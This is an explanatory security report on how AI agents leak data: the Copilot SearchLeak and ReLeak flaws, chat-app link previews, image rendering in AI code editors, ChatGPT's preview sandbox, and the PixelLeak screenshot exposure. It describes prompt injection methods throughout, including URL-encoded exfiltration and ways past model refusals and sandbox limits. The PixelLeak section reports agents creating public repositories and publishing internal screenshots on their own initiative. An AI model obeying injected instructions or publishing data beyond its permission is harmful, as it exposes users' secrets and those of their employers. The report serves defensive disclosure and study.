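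SearchLeak affected Copilot Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim only had to click a link to the search page on a real Microsoft domain. Like many search links, it contained a query, but Copilot treated the query as instructions and began to carry them out as the page opened. It searched the mailbox and put what it found into an image address, and Bing delivered the data to the attacker.

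In the published demonstration, the attack stole the subject line of one email. Services often send login codes by email, and a code in a subject line can let an attacker into another account if they use it within a few minutes. The same method could reach anything the employee had access to, including calendar entries, meeting notes and files on salaries or planned acquisitions. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* also lists connected business systems.

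Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Customers had nothing to install. Varonis had already found the same kind of one-click leak, called Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the approach also worked on the business version, which Microsoft is supposed to protect more heavily.

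Taler advises companies to look for Copilot search links that contain HTML or instructions, and to review their allowlists for services that fetch other addresses. He also recommends that software clean an AI system's reply as it appears on the screen rather than afterwards. His advice that employees inspect links before clicking would probably have helped less, because this link led to the genuine Microsoft site and office workers routinely open long Microsoft links.

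Bing was again the relay in one of the ReLeak flaws, which Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* on 3 December for Cato AI Labs. Cato AI Labs is the new name of the team that found EchoLeak at Aim Security, which the network security company Cato Networks bought in September 2025. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot read it while answering an unrelated question. Copilot then wrote an image address containing confidential data, the browser loaded the image, and Bing's servers forwarded the data. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report on the findings, compares this to the channel in SearchLeak, except that the victim no longer had to click a link.

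Microsoft was slow to stop leaks through Bing. It fixed SearchLeak in early June, but one of the three flaws Cato reported between 29 July and 20 August still sent data through Bing. Microsoft closed that route on 15 November, about three months after Cato's last report and more than five months after the SearchLeak fix. Most likely, the June fix stopped Copilot from acting on instructions in a search link, or cleaned its replies sooner, but left Bing able to pass on image addresses. Microsoft may also have had technical reasons to keep Bing on the list, since Copilot uses it to show pictures from the web.

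It is also unclear what Microsoft changed in November. It might have removed Bing from the list, restricted Bing's image feature or blocked the addresses before they reached the browser. If it only blocked the addresses, an attacker who found another way to get an image address into Copilot's reply could use the same route again.

### Files that nobody opened

The other display-related flaw in ReLeak worked through Microsoft's servers rather than the victim's browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in the user's storage. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that hidden instructions could make Copilot save a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. When Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background, the data left the victim's company.

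In Cato's tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot ended. The employee did not have to open the file and might not have known it existed. Storage services commonly process new files automatically, for example to make thumbnails or index text. A person who uploads a document has little reason to worry about the links in it, but the files in Cato's tests came from an agent that had just read a stranger's email.

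No allowlist on Copilot's web page could have stopped this leak, because Microsoft's servers made the request, possibly after the user had closed the page. The user's employer would also have had trouble blocking the request, because it did not come from the employer's network. Protection has to be in the program that processes the files, which could block requests to outside addresses, or in Copilot, which could leave those addresses out of its output.

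Cato also found that code run by Copilot could bypass the network restrictions of its sealed-off environment and send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on 17 September.

### Has Microsoft made progress since EchoLeak?

Faisal quotes Cato as concluding that "too little progress has been made". Cato says that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against indirect prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks. Faisal adds that each new ability, such as displaying images, writing files or running code, created another way for data to leak.

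Nobody has solved the problem of recognising hidden instructions, so failing at it is weak evidence against Microsoft in particular. Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened in EchoLeak, where an email from outside makes a model use private data elsewhere in its context. Willison saw this as ordinary prompt injection and thought it hardly needed its own name.

Since Microsoft expects some injections to succeed, a fairer test is whether data can still get out once Copilot has followed an attacker's instructions. Microsoft does worse on this test than one would hope, because Bing still worked as a relay after researchers had publicly described it as one, even though Microsoft had promised to look for variants of reported problems. The Office files case is more forgivable, since the risk came from combining two features that are each harmless in normal use.

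Cato sells products that protect companies' AI systems, and Varonis sells data security, so both benefit when customers doubt Microsoft's defences. Their accounts of the flaws are still credible, because Microsoft issued fixes. Cato's view that progress has been "too little" is an opinion, formed by people who had spent months looking for failures.

The researchers also directed AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse why Copilot refused and adjust the next attempt. Antipov does not say how much time this saved, but it suggests that companies can no longer assume a weak allowlist entry will go unnoticed just because checking every service by hand is tedious. Microsoft could use agents to search its own products in the same way.

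Microsoft responded to the ReLeak reports mainly by fixing the flaws on its own servers, and according to its advisory, customers don't need to do anything. At publication, Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. Microsoft has found no evidence that anyone misused SearchLeak. It is best placed to check, because requests through Bing and Microsoft's file processing passed through its own machines. An outside company would have struggled to notice such an attack, so the absence of customer reports is weak evidence that none happened.

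### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5, which counts as high. Articles about EchoLeak give either score. Both ratings used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from a set of judgements about a flaw.

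The record in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, contains both sets of judgements. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attacker could act over the internet, without an account, without much difficulty and without any action by the victim. They also agreed that the flaw seriously threatened the confidentiality of data and did not stop the service from working. They disagreed on two points:

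| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No |
| Integrity: can the attacker alter data? | To a limited extent | No |
| Ease of attack | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Calculation | 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) | 3.6 + 3.9 |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* defines the score as the sum of the numbers for impact and ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place and limited to 10. If the scope changes, the formula calculates the impact differently and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The NVD's score would have been 8.6 if it had accepted only Microsoft's judgement on scope, and 8.2 if it had accepted only the judgement on integrity.

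CVE Find's *CVE 2020 1733*, a page about an unrelated flaw, explains that a scope change occurs when the harm crosses a "security/trust boundary". Whether EchoLeak did this depends on where the boundary lies. If Copilot and the mailbox are separate components, a flaw in one exposed the other, but the harm stayed inside the boundary if Microsoft 365 is a single system, run by one company with one set of user permissions. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack gained privileges across trust boundaries, which favours Microsoft's view.

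The record includes no reason for the judgement on integrity. Microsoft may have considered that an attacker who controls Copilot can also change the answer that the employee reads. That seems reasonable, though changing the answer is a different harm from leaking data.

CVSS scores describe how bad a flaw could be, not how likely an attack is. On 14 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded that it knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak, but that attackers could automate it and its technical impact was total. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026 it still gave EchoLeak a probability of about 7%, higher than for 94% of other vulnerabilities. That estimate makes little sense, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers and no customer can still be using the unpatched version.

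Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical under its own system but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) report that the NVD gave it 7.5. Expert Insights says this was because the NVD assumed the attack needed no action by the user. The Next Web disputes the 7.5 and says Microsoft's and the NVD's records both show 6.5. The NVD may have corrected its entry between the articles, since SearchLeak did require a click.

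The click alone doesn't explain why Microsoft scored SearchLeak so far below EchoLeak. With a required click added to Microsoft's judgements for EchoLeak, the formula still gives 8.2. Microsoft must have judged something else more leniently for SearchLeak, probably scope or integrity, even though in both cases Copilot followed a stranger's instructions and a Microsoft service delivered the data. The scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worse. Antipov could not confirm any public scores for ReLeak's image and file flaws when Cato published.

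Some news coverage has confused the two flaws. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft Addresses Critical EchoLeak Vulnerability in M365 Copilot AI*, reported on 16 June 2026 that Microsoft had "recently" fixed EchoLeak, and gave Aim Security as the finder and 9.3 as the score. But the article appeared a day after Varonis published and mentioned stolen two-factor codes, which suggests that the news was about SearchLeak. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) arrived by email, needed no click and used the Teams proxy, while SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) needed a click on a link and used Bing. An administrator who looked up the CVE number in Miller's article would have found a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a year earlier.

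## What happens when an agent posts in a chat app that previews links?

Microsoft runs both Copilot and the page that shows its answers, so it could fix the Copilot leaks on its own servers. Many agents instead post in another company's chat app, such as a workplace chatbot in Slack or a personal agent in Telegram. Their answers arrive as ordinary chat messages. If an answer contains a link, the app may fetch the linked page for a preview, as it does when a person posts a link.

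Without a preview, a link with private data in its address leaks that data when someone clicks it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack in which an attacker's message made Slack AI, Slack's own assistant, offer a user a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the user's private access key, which was sent to the attacker when the user clicked.

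With previews on, the same kind of link can leak data without a click, because the chat app requests the page automatically. In Slack and several other apps, the company's server sends the request. The user may notice an odd link, but deleting the message can't undo the request.

The agent's own permissions don't prevent this. An agent allowed to post messages but not visit websites would still be following its rules, because it only writes text and the chat company's server makes the web request. As with Copilot's Office files, an employer's firewall probably wouldn't help either.

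### Rehberger's warning about Slack apps

Johann Rehberger warned developers about this in August 2024, in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* on Embrace The Red. His example was a Slack chatbot that can analyse websites. Instructions on a web page could make the chatbot post a link containing something from earlier in the conversation. Willison, who had followed prompt injection closely for years, wrote that he hadn't thought of this kind of leak before.

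The remedy in Slack is to turn off link previews by setting two options, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false when a program posts a message. The first controls previews of pages that are mainly text, and the second controls those of images, video and audio.

According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. A developer who turns off only one type of preview may therefore see no preview in the chat even though Slack still requests the page. Slack tells developers to set the options for both types of preview to false to stop the request.

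By August 2026, Slack's documentation also advised developers to consider turning off previews for messages written by a language model, but Slack still left previews on by default for messages from apps. The documentation is a little confusing about this default, because one example shows a link to a text page that gets no preview unless the developer asks for one. This makes little difference to leaks, because Slack can request the page whether or not a preview appears.

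### A connector limited to one private channel

Developers can easily overlook these options. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reports that Anthropic's Slack connector left link previews on. Anthropic published the connector as an example when it introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software.

Even if a user restricted this connector to a single private channel, link previews could still send data outside it, because Slack would request any link posted there from the server in the link's address. The user might think it safe to let the agent post without asking first, since only colleagues could read the messages.

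Rehberger demonstrated this with Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers. The user asked the agent to summarize a document and post the summary for their team. Hidden instructions in the document made the agent copy the latest message from another Slack channel into a link and post that link in the private channel. When Slack's preview bot fetched the link, it sent the message to Rehberger's server. In a second demonstration, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read a malicious source file and leaked an access key from the developer's computer.

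Rehberger reported the problem on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the connector two days later. He could not tell whether the report had prompted this. Anthropic had no plans to fix security flaws in the connectors it had retired, even though people were still downloading this one more than 14,000 times a week. (Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users was probably lower.)

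VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-34072, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, and says it affects all default installations. Rehberger scored it 7.5. Either number could mislead a particular user, because the danger depends on what else the agent can read. If the agent has no private data and sees only trusted text, there is little to steal and no attacker feeding it instructions.

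Rehberger recommends that AI connectors for chat apps leave previews off by default. Developers could add a list of approved sites for people who want some previews.

### PromptArmor's test

In February 2026, PromptArmor tried to find out which combinations of agent and chat app were exposed. Its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a public website, AITextRisk.com, where people could test the agents they used. The site logged each preview request and the data in the requested URL.

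Preview robots often identify themselves, so PromptArmor could chart which ones visited most. But it couldn't tell from a request by Slack's robot which agent had written the link, so participants had to "claim" their own log entries and name the agent. They could also report agents whose links had produced no preview.

Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists combinations that made previews, including Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building company agents), Slack with certain bots, and Discord. PromptArmor singled out OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run themselves and talk to through chat apps. OpenClaw was exposed in Telegram with its default settings, and PromptArmor published the setting that turns the previews off.

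The test is good evidence that these combinations can leak, because it shows directly whether the request reached the site. It is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because people chose which agents to test, and a popular agent would get more reports than an obscure one. PromptArmor also relied on participants to identify the agent, and an administrator with the same agent might use different settings.

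Reports that a combination was safe are weaker evidence. A missing request could mean that the developer had turned previews off, but it could also mean that the participant made a mistake or the agent changed the link. The log also could not show how easily a stranger's hidden instructions would have made the agent write the address.

### Have the defaults changed?

OpenClaw has since changed some of its defaults, but apparently not the one that PromptArmor criticised.

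| Chat app | OpenClaw's default | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Previews on | August 2026 |
| Discord | Previews hidden | September 2026 |
| Slack | Link previews off | October 2026 |

OpenClaw's *Telegram* page still listed link previews as on by default six months after the test. Users can turn them off if they know about the setting.

In May 2026, OpenClaw added Slack preview settings in a test release, letting users turn previews off for the agent without changing the whole workspace. By October, link previews were off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Slack* guide. The guide gives no default for the separate media setting, so a cautious user would turn that off too.

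According to OpenClaw's *Discord message behavior*, OpenClaw suppresses the link previews Discord would otherwise add. It is unclear whether Discord's servers still fetch the link. Hiding the preview protects private data only if it also prevents that fetch.

Turning off link previews may not stop images inside a message from loading. In 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack on Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can work with a user's files and send Teams messages. The victim had added a Skill, a file of instructions for the agent, that came from an attacker. When the victim asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent sent a Teams message containing remote images. The image addresses included links that opened the victim's files without a login, and these links leaked when somebody viewed the message. The attacker could then use them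 to download whole files, which would not fit in an image address.

### An agent that previews addresses for itself

Previews can also help an attacker get instructions to an agent. Some agents automatically fetch any address the user mentions and add the page's title, description and text to the model's input. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies this design and calls the resulting attack implicit prompt injection, because the user may never see the title or description that contains the instructions.

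Unlike in Slack, the preview here only brings in the hostile text, and the agent itself sends the data out using a tool for making web requests. Removing or restricting that tool would prevent this leak but not the one in Slack, where the agent needs no web tool.

The four researchers, who work at eBay, built the whole system locally. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page, and the agent's input included a secret, such as an access key, alongside the page's text. One server supplied pages with hidden instructions, and another recorded any request the agent sent to the attacker.

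The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88.1%. (The paper's summary gives the rate as about 89%.) Half of the 480 runs used more complicated instructions, which failed more often. In the 240 runs with simpler instructions, the agent contacted the server 238 times, and in about 232 of those runs it sent sensitive data in the first request. The instructions worked about equally well in the title, the main text or a link, and almost as well in the page's description. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

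In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply was a harmless-looking summary. A safety check that read only the reply would have missed these attacks because the evidence was in the agent's web requests.

Lan and colleagues also tested some defences, with 30 runs for each. A standing instruction to ignore commands from web pages reduced the runs with a leak from 30 to 20. Labels around the page's text made no difference alone, and combining them with the instruction still left 17 runs with a leak. A list of approved domains, enforced when the agent used its web tool, blocked every request. This was an easy test, since the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include.

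The paper records no attempts to send data when a filter looked for random-seeming text in addresses. The paper suggests that the model avoided such addresses while the filter was on. But a filter that acts after the model has written an address shouldn't change what the model writes, so the figure may reflect some other difference between the runs.

### Does a local test represent real products?

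The 88.1% rate probably isn't a good estimate for any commercial agent. The researchers gave the model very few standing instructions, put the secret directly in its input and told it exactly how to use the web tool. They acknowledge that these choices favoured the attacker. They tested one small model from 2024 and avoided commercial systems because of the companies' terms of service and possible legal trouble.

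They nevertheless call their rate a lower bound, because they used simple instructions and a determined attacker could write better ones. That would be true for the agent they tested, but not necessarily for a product whose maker has trained the model to resist injections, removed hidden text from pages and required approval for unusual requests.

Lan and colleagues argue that a stronger model might be more vulnerable because it follows instructions and uses tools more reliably. This is plausible if the model can't identify whose instructions it is following, but developers also train stronger models to do that. Testing one model isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

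The finding about replies should apply beyond this model, because it depends on how agents work rather than on this model's weaknesses. An agent that can make a web request and then write a normal answer can leak data without mentioning it. Companies that test agents therefore need to record network requests as well as replies. For an agent in a chat app, they also need a test address on a server whose log they can read, because the agent's own records won't include requests made by Slack or Telegram.

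### Who should turn the previews off?

A change by the chat company would protect the most people. The company makes the request for the preview, and it can usually tell which messages come from an app. It could turn off previews for app messages unless the developer asked for them, which would protect customers whose developers had never heard of the problem. But this would also affect many apps that have nothing to do with AI. An app that posts news stories, for example, would lose its thumbnails until somebody updated it.

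PromptArmor suggests a narrower change, where chat companies offer preview settings for particular chats or channels. An organization could then turn previews off where agents post and keep them elsewhere. These settings would also cover agents that post under a person's name, as OpenClaw can in Slack, which a rule for app accounts alone would miss.

Slack's advice on permissions in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* (Kemple, updated April 2026) doesn't mention link previews. The article classes permission to post messages as low-risk and suggests always allowing it, but says permission to read a channel's history should need approval. Administrators can have Slack automatically approve apps that request only low-risk permissions. This makes sense for what an app can do inside Slack, but an agent that can only post there could still have access to a mailbox or a company's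 code elsewhere. If previews are on, permission to post also gives the agent a way to send that data out.

The agent's developer can act without waiting for Slack, because the developer knows that a language model wrote the message and Slack already provides the two settings. Apostol reports that PromptArmor puts most of the responsibility on the chat platforms, but in its own article PromptArmor assigns it to both platforms and developers. It wants platforms to offer the controls, and developers to use them or pass the choice on to users. But relying on developers requires each of them to get this right in every app their agent supports. OpenClaw has different defaults for different apps, and no one was left to update Anthropic's connector.

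Workspace administrators have less useful tools. Slack's *Manage link previews* describes how to block previews from a particular website, but the steps start from a preview that has already appeared. Slack has contacted the site by then, so the block can help only with later links. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how individual users can stop seeing previews. This presumably changes only their own view, since Slack still has to make the preview for everyone else in the channel.

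Webex gives administrators more control, letting them turn link previews on or off for the whole organisation or for chosen groups. It also checks links with Google Safe Browsing before previewing them, but a new site might pass this check, as it might in Gemini.

An administrator who has to approve a Slack agent can at least require the developer to turn off both types of preview first. The administrator can easily check that they are off by asking the agent to post a harmless link to a page on the company's own website, then looking in the site's log for a visit from Slack's robot.

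## Which previews in code editors, page viewers and shared files make the same requests?

Many code editors now include an agent that can read a project's files, change them and run commands. The agent replies in a chat panel beside the code. In 2025, researchers found that several of these panels loaded images from any address the agent wrote, as Bing Chat had done two years earlier.

### Why a code editor has so much to lose

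An agent has to read a program's source code to repair it, and many companies keep that code secret. The agent can usually read credentials too. Programs need passwords or access keys to reach a database, a cloud service or a paid AI model, and developers often keep these in a settings file called .env. They take care not to publish this file with the code, but on their own computers it is in the project folder with the files the agent is working on.

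Most access keys are short enough to fit in an image URL. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, possibly at the owner's expense, until the owner cancels it.

Hostile instructions can also get into an editor easily. Developers routinely open code that strangers wrote, and a comment in a source file can contain instructions for the agent. So can a web page or a support ticket. Just asking the agent to explain a file may expose it to these instructions.

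The table lists the four products whose display features researchers reported in 2025.

| Product | What it displayed | What could leave | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amp | Images in replies | Chat messages, the .env file | Fixed soon after a report on 14 June |
| Cursor | Images inside diagrams | Access keys, stored memories, anything else in the chat | Fixed in version 1.3 in July, then again in version 1.7 |
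| Continue | Images in replies | Chat messages, local files | Fixed on 21 August, a day after the report |
| Google Antigravity | Images in replies | The .env file | Listed as a known issue in November, with fixes in progress |

### Images in Continue and Amp

Continue is an open-source assistant that developers can add to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes how the assistant loaded external images automatically, so earlier chat messages or a local file's contents could leak in an image's address.

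VerSprite, a security company, tested the attack with instructions in a code file and on a web page. With the code file, the developer only had to ask about that file. With the web page, Continue first asked for permission to read the page, so VerSprite calls this version a one-click attack. That click only allowed Continue to read the hostile text. Continue then loaded the image without asking, and loading it sent the data out.

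Continue's developers released a fix the day after VerSprite reported the problem. The assistant now asks before loading an external image, and it restricts access to certain files. Restricting file access helps even if an attacker finds another way to send data out, because there is less to steal. Asking first keeps images available to people who want them, but it depends on the developer using the assistant to recognise a suspicious address. GitHub avoided this weakness by removing images from Copilot Chat.

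Continue can also work with a model that runs on the developer's own computer, which some people choose to keep their code private. A local model would not have prevented this leak, because the editor requests the image over the internet wherever the model runs.

Johann Rehberger found the same flaw in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, he tried a demonstration he had made much earlier, and it happened to work. The model sometimes refused to read secrets and send them away, but Rehberger found a way past the refusals. In Microsoft's terms, the refusals were a probabilistic defence, and the image display had no deterministic defence behind it. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw soon after he reported it.

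### Diagrams in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor for programming with AI. Its chat can display diagrams that the agent writes in Mermaid, a notation for describing flowcharts in text. A Mermaid diagram can include a picture, and Cursor loaded the picture from any server without requiring the user's approval.

Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* reports two demonstrations that Rehberger gave the company. One leaked access keys from a project's configuration file, and the other leaked the "memories" that Cursor had stored about the developer. Anything else the agent could bring into the chat, such as Slack messages or tickets from a connected system, was also at risk. The finished diagram appeared all at once, so the developer had no chance to see a large amount of data leaving.

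Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. Cursor resolved it on 7 July and included the fix in version 1.3, released on 29 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025), the official record, includes CISA's assessment of 4 August. CISA knew of no exploitation, judged that the attack could not be automated, and rated its technical impact as partial. It had rated EchoLeak as more serious on the last two points. This seems reasonable, because EchoLeak's attacker only had to send an email, while Cursor's had to get hostile text into a developer's project or research.

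The first fix was incomplete. NIST's *CVE-2025-61589 Detail*, published on 3 October, reports that researchers found more ways to make Cursor load images inside diagrams, and that version 1.7 blocked them. Developers who updated promptly in July were therefore still exposed for about two months, and those who read only the first record had no reason to suspect it.

Cursor's flaw shows that images can come from formats other than Markdown. A filter that looks for Markdown images in a reply may miss one inside a diagram, because a different part of the editor draws the diagram. Blocking requests to unknown servers from the whole chat panel is probably easier than finding every format that can contain an image.

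### Google Antigravity

Google released its own AI code editor, Antigravity, in November 2025. It was largely based on Windsurf, another editor, whose code Google had licensed non-exclusively for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google had not corrected them.

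Rehberger described five problems in Antigravity, two of which could send data out through a web request. The editor loaded images that its agent had written into a reply, and it had a tool that read web pages without asking the developer. Either could leak the contents of the .env file. He considered most of the fixes relatively simple and suggested that developers consider other editors in the meantime.

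Google's replies to researchers were inconsistent. According to Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a user called p1njc70r had already reported the image leak and said that Google classed it as "intended behavior". After more reports arrived, Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes. It did not pay rewards for reports of listed issues. In the list, as quoted in a forum discussion copied on Brian Lovin's website, Google acknowledged that the agent could leak files through addresses in Markdown, and that although the agent was cautious with sensitive files, "there's no enforcement".

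Google also pointed a researcher to this list for a somewhat different flaw. deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reports that Google called that behaviour expected, a known issue and out of scope. These descriptions don't fit together very well, because if Google was planning to fix the behaviour, it presumably didn't intend to keep it. The most charitable reading is that Google intended the editor to display images and had not yet dealt with the consequences.

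Google was at least open about the problem, and a company doesn't need to pay researchers for reporting what it already knows. But a list on a website for security researchers is a poor way to warn developers, because most of them will never read it. Google's Gemini app also already had a Markdown sanitizer that blocked external images, so Google should have been able to delay Antigravity's release until it had a similar protection.

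PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes another route besides images, an attack through a helper that operates a web browser for the agent. Willison notes that this helper could visit only listed sites by default, but the list included a service where anyone can create an address and read the requests that arrive, so it would not stop an attacker. PromptArmor says Google's approach to this risk was a disclaimer. In June 2026, Odson and Morris reported in *Faking the Pipeline* that Antigravity's chat still loaded remote images.

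Willison advises developers to give the agent only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gets little of value. This doesn't protect the source code, but it works however the credentials leak, and developers can do it without waiting for the vendor.

### Which tools ask before they fetch a page?

Many coding agents can also fetch web pages, for example to read a software library's documentation. Hidden instructions can get an agent to leak data through this tool, so vendors mostly make the agent ask the user before fetching a page.

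*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares eight widely used coding agents without naming them, because vendors were still dealing with the researchers' reports. Four had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and only one of these fetched pages without the user's approval.

By default, that agent's context included information about the computer and the project, and the contents of any files the developer had open. A developer editing a settings file would already have given the agent the credentials in it. Lee and colleagues reported the missing approval to the vendor.

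Eight products are too few to say much about the market, and the vendors may have changed them since. The comparison does suggest that requiring the user's approval before fetching a page was normal in 2025. But an editor with that requirement might still load an image from the same server without approval, as Continue did. Continue's developers had evidently thought of fetching a page as network access and loading an image as a way to display text nicely.

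Approval prompts also become less effective the more often they appear. A developer who has approved twenty harmless pages in a morning is unlikely to read the next address carefully. If the prompt shows the full address, they have a fair chance of noticing private data in it, at least if that data is recognisable.

### Why chat products run web pages in a sandbox

Some chat products can display a whole web page in a conversation. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT for a mortgage calculator and try it in the chat. ChatGPT writes the page in HTML and JavaScript, and a preview runs it.

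This is riskier than displaying an image, which can only cause a request, because a page can contain a program. If the chat product ran that program as part of its own website, the browser would treat it as the product's own code. The program could then read the user's cookies and stored data, and perhaps act as the user in their account.

Chat products therefore run these pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area with fewer permissions than the rest of the app. The sandbox should block two kinds of access:

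- **To the app.** The page should not be able to read cookies, stored data or other conversations, or do anything in the user's name.
- **To the internet.** The page should not be able to contact outside servers unless the user agrees. This has to cover images, scripts and fonts, and also any attempt to send the user to a different address.

The restriction on internet access matters even if the first restriction works perfectly, because the page itself may contain private data, such as the figures in a household spending chart the user asked for. The restrictions also need to apply while the page is running. Checking the text of the model's reply is not enough, because a program can build an address as it runs.

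A strict sandbox breaks many useful pages because they need the internet. A map has to load map images, and a currency converter needs today's rates. Asking the user for consent is a compromise, but it has the same weakness as the consent prompts in code editors.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT's page preview

In autumn 2026, two security companies disclosed separate flaws in ChatGPT's preview. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) covers both.

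Parameter Labs published the first in late October. An attacker could prepare a ChatGPT conversation containing a hostile page and share it through ChatGPT's ordinary sharing feature. If the recipient opened the conversation and clicked the preview once, the page's code ran outside the sandbox, with access to the recipient's logged-in account. This was worse than an image leak, which reveals only what the agent put in the address, because the attacker could act as the recipient and take over the account. As with SearchLeak, the link led to a genuine site, so checking its domain would not have helped.

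Check Point disclosed the second flaw on 5 November 2026, after OpenAI fixed it on 18 September. The flaw let content in a preview bypass the restrictions on outgoing requests and send chat data to an attacker. In ChatGPT's desktop app, this could happen without a click. The attacker could also display a false message, such as a ChatGPT update notice, to persuade the user to install malware.

The second flaw worked even if the user had turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests to make exfiltration harder. People who turn it on have probably thought about the risk and may share more sensitive material because they feel protected. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that security controls for AI are "only as strong as the wider application environment around them".

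According to Check Point, the two flaws were different weaknesses in the same component. Both were dangerous because ChatGPT displayed a stranger's program inside an app that held the user's private chats, and neither was a failure of the language model. In the first case, the hostile page could arrive ready-made in a shared conversation, so training ChatGPT to resist prompt injection would not have stopped it. Browser makers have worked for decades on isolating untrusted programs and still regularly repair their sandboxes, so chat companies probably have more flaws of this kind.

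### PixelLeak

Agents also create files for other people to view. In the ReLeak attack, Copilot saved Office files that caused requests when Microsoft's servers processed them. In a case that came to light in September 2026, agents exposed files simply by putting them on a public website.

Developers usually ask colleagues to review a change before it becomes part of a program. On GitHub, they do this with a pull request, a page that describes the proposed change. If the change affects what users see, reviewers like to have before-and-after screenshots, and many developers now have an agent provide them.

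*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September, reports that agents had often put these screenshots where anyone could download them. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in more than 900 public repositories (project storage spaces on GitHub). The headline of Corvin (2026), *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives the exact number of organisations.

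Some of the images were sensitive. A manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees exposed a utility company's billing records after a developer asked an agent to check a fix to a billing screen. Images from a financial company showed an internal system for moving money, including a withdrawal screen for a named client. Others showed companies' unreleased features.

The agents were trying to get around a limitation of GitHub. People can add a picture to a pull request by uploading it in their browser, but the agents worked through GitHub's command-line program, which couldn't upload pictures. They also couldn't store the picture in the company's private repository and link to it, because GitHub's image proxy fetches pictures without logging in, so reviewers would have seen a broken image.

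Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, using Opus 5. The researchers asked it to change the colour of a heading in a private version of Minesweeper and show them the result. The agent worked out that the proxy could not load a private picture, so it created a new public repository and put two screenshots there. In its explanation, the agent also mentioned a requirement that the project contain only one file. That requirement made the task somewhat artificial, although by the agent's reasoning a picture stored in the project would not have displayed anyway.

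Such a habit can spread quickly. At one software company, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill (a reusable set of instructions) and were applying it to every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

At about a third of the affected organisations, the method came from gitshot, a small open-source tool that developers were running to publish screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations the agent found this tool by itself, but elsewhere a developer may have chosen it, so some of the exposure might have happened without AI. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026) points out that all the figures come from Glow, which sells security products.

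### Accidental exposure and induced leaks

No attacker caused PixelLeak. In every case that Glow investigated, a developer made an ordinary request and the agent carried it out carelessly. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, adds that nothing was stolen, but that is harder to know because anyone could have downloaded the images while they were public.

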